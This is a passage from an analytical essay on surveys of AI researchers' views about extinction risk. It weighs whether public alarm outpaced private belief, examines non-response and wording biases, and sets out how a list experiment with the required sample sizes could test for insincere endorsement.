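*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who rated each risk anonymously, saw how others had reasoned, and could then revise their ratings. This let them learn from one another without social pressure. IDM reports that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a "catastrophe" could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy, so we can infer little about extinction from this result. Many of the participants also worked on AI risk or governance professionally.

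In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers directly about slowing down. It ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the executives' calls for a slower pace. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which probably describes the same survey, Sandle (2026) says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The two figures are consistent if over a tenth wanted to stop altogether. With only 103 respondents, the first figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, even if the sample was random. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

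### Public mood and private answers

Surveys taken before and after the 2023 statements can help to separate the explanations for the wave of signatures. If researchers had become worried because respected colleagues were signing, their anonymous estimates of the danger should have risen between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. But the median probability they gave for an outcome as bad as extinction hardly changed, staying about where it had been since 2016. They were evidently willing to change their minds about AI, because over the same period the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

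Public concern thus grew much faster than private concern. People may have begun to say what they had long thought, or they may have begun to exaggerate. The first explanation is more likely, because private concern was already high before 2023 and far exceeded public endorsement. The 2022 survey also supports the Center for AI Safety's claim that many experts were worried but silent. Medians are too crude to rule out that some people learned from the letters, particularly as the 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier one.

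Kuran's theory also predicts that exaggerated support will fade when the social reward disappears. A monthly count of news stories or public statements about extinction would be a good measure of this, and the judgement of journalists who followed the debate is a rougher one. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026 says that people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until that summer's incidents. Attention had moved to the money AI could make and the economic risks. That matches the change in tone from Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to his 2025 testimony.

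The December 2024 survey took place during that period, and researchers' anonymous answers were slightly higher than in 2023. If their private beliefs had only followed fashion, the answers should have dropped. By then, the public debate was more likely to understate researchers' worry than to overstate it. But an editor's impression of who is winning an argument doesn't show how much individual researchers were saying in public, and those who had signed in 2023 may have had no new letter to sign.

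### Who answered, and what they meant

The largest uncertainty is how non-respondents would have answered. In 2023, about 1,050 respondents gave at least 10% even on the wording that produced the lowest share. The true share among the 20,000 could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if no non-respondents would have done the same, to about 91%, if all of them would have. A commenter on the forum page *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that the share was towards the lower end, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

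There are good reasons to doubt a very large bias of this kind. The invitation didn't reveal that the survey would ask about extinction, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it. AI Impacts inferred from a small informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If that is right and none of them believed in a substantial risk, the lowest share would fall only from 37.8% to about 35%. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

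Grace's best argument is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of AI smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%, so committed activists can't be responsible for that figure. But this makes the figure look less like a considered belief. Someone who has barely thought about extinction and must type a number may choose 5% to mean "unlikely" and be just as willing to accept 0.01%. Those who wrote 10% or more are less likely to have meant a negligible chance, which is a reason to use that threshold when counting believers.

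Answers to this survey depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the questions about extinction encourage alarming answers. The four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians, which is somewhat reassuring, but all of them prompted respondents to think about extinction.

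The Harvard event shows how much the results depend on who is asked. Before it started, the audience put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but most of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend an event about AI risk. The signatories of the extinction statement were also a selected group, probably more worried than the average researcher, so judging them by that average would make them look less sincere than they were.

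The surveys are least informative about company employees. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies have published less in recent years, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Their employers signed the statement, and these researchers may have felt the most pressure to agree. No survey asked the same people what they believed before and after they signed.

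### Hiding each answer in a count

An anonymous survey requires people to trust the promise of anonymity. A list experiment avoids this by hiding most respondents' views on the sensitive statement even from the researcher. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups and asks each person only how many statements on a list are true of them. One group's list has four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed papers for a conference this year". The other group's list adds a sensitive one, such as "I think reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

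Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages, and any difference comes from the sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.6, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The researcher could then ask a third group to endorse that statement publicly, under their names. If 60% did, public endorsement would exceed private agreement by ten points. The harmless statements need to be chosen carefully, because a person who says that all five statements are true has revealed her answer to the sensitive one.

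The surveys described here asked for people's opinions directly, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a list experiment on extinction from AI. One would need an enormous sample, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(2/n)

Splitting all 2,778 respondents of the 2023 survey into two groups would give a margin of error of about seven points either way. The campus experiments suggested that perhaps a few in every hundred invited experts would have signed against their private opinion, and such a survey could easily miss a gap that small. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 24,600 respondents, which is more researchers than AI Impacts was able to contact.

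Even if all of the first 350 signatories of the extinction statement replied, the margin of error would be 21 points. The pause letter has 31,810 signatories, which allows a better test. If 5,000 of them took part, the margin would be about five and a half points, small enough to show whether a large share privately rejected the pause.
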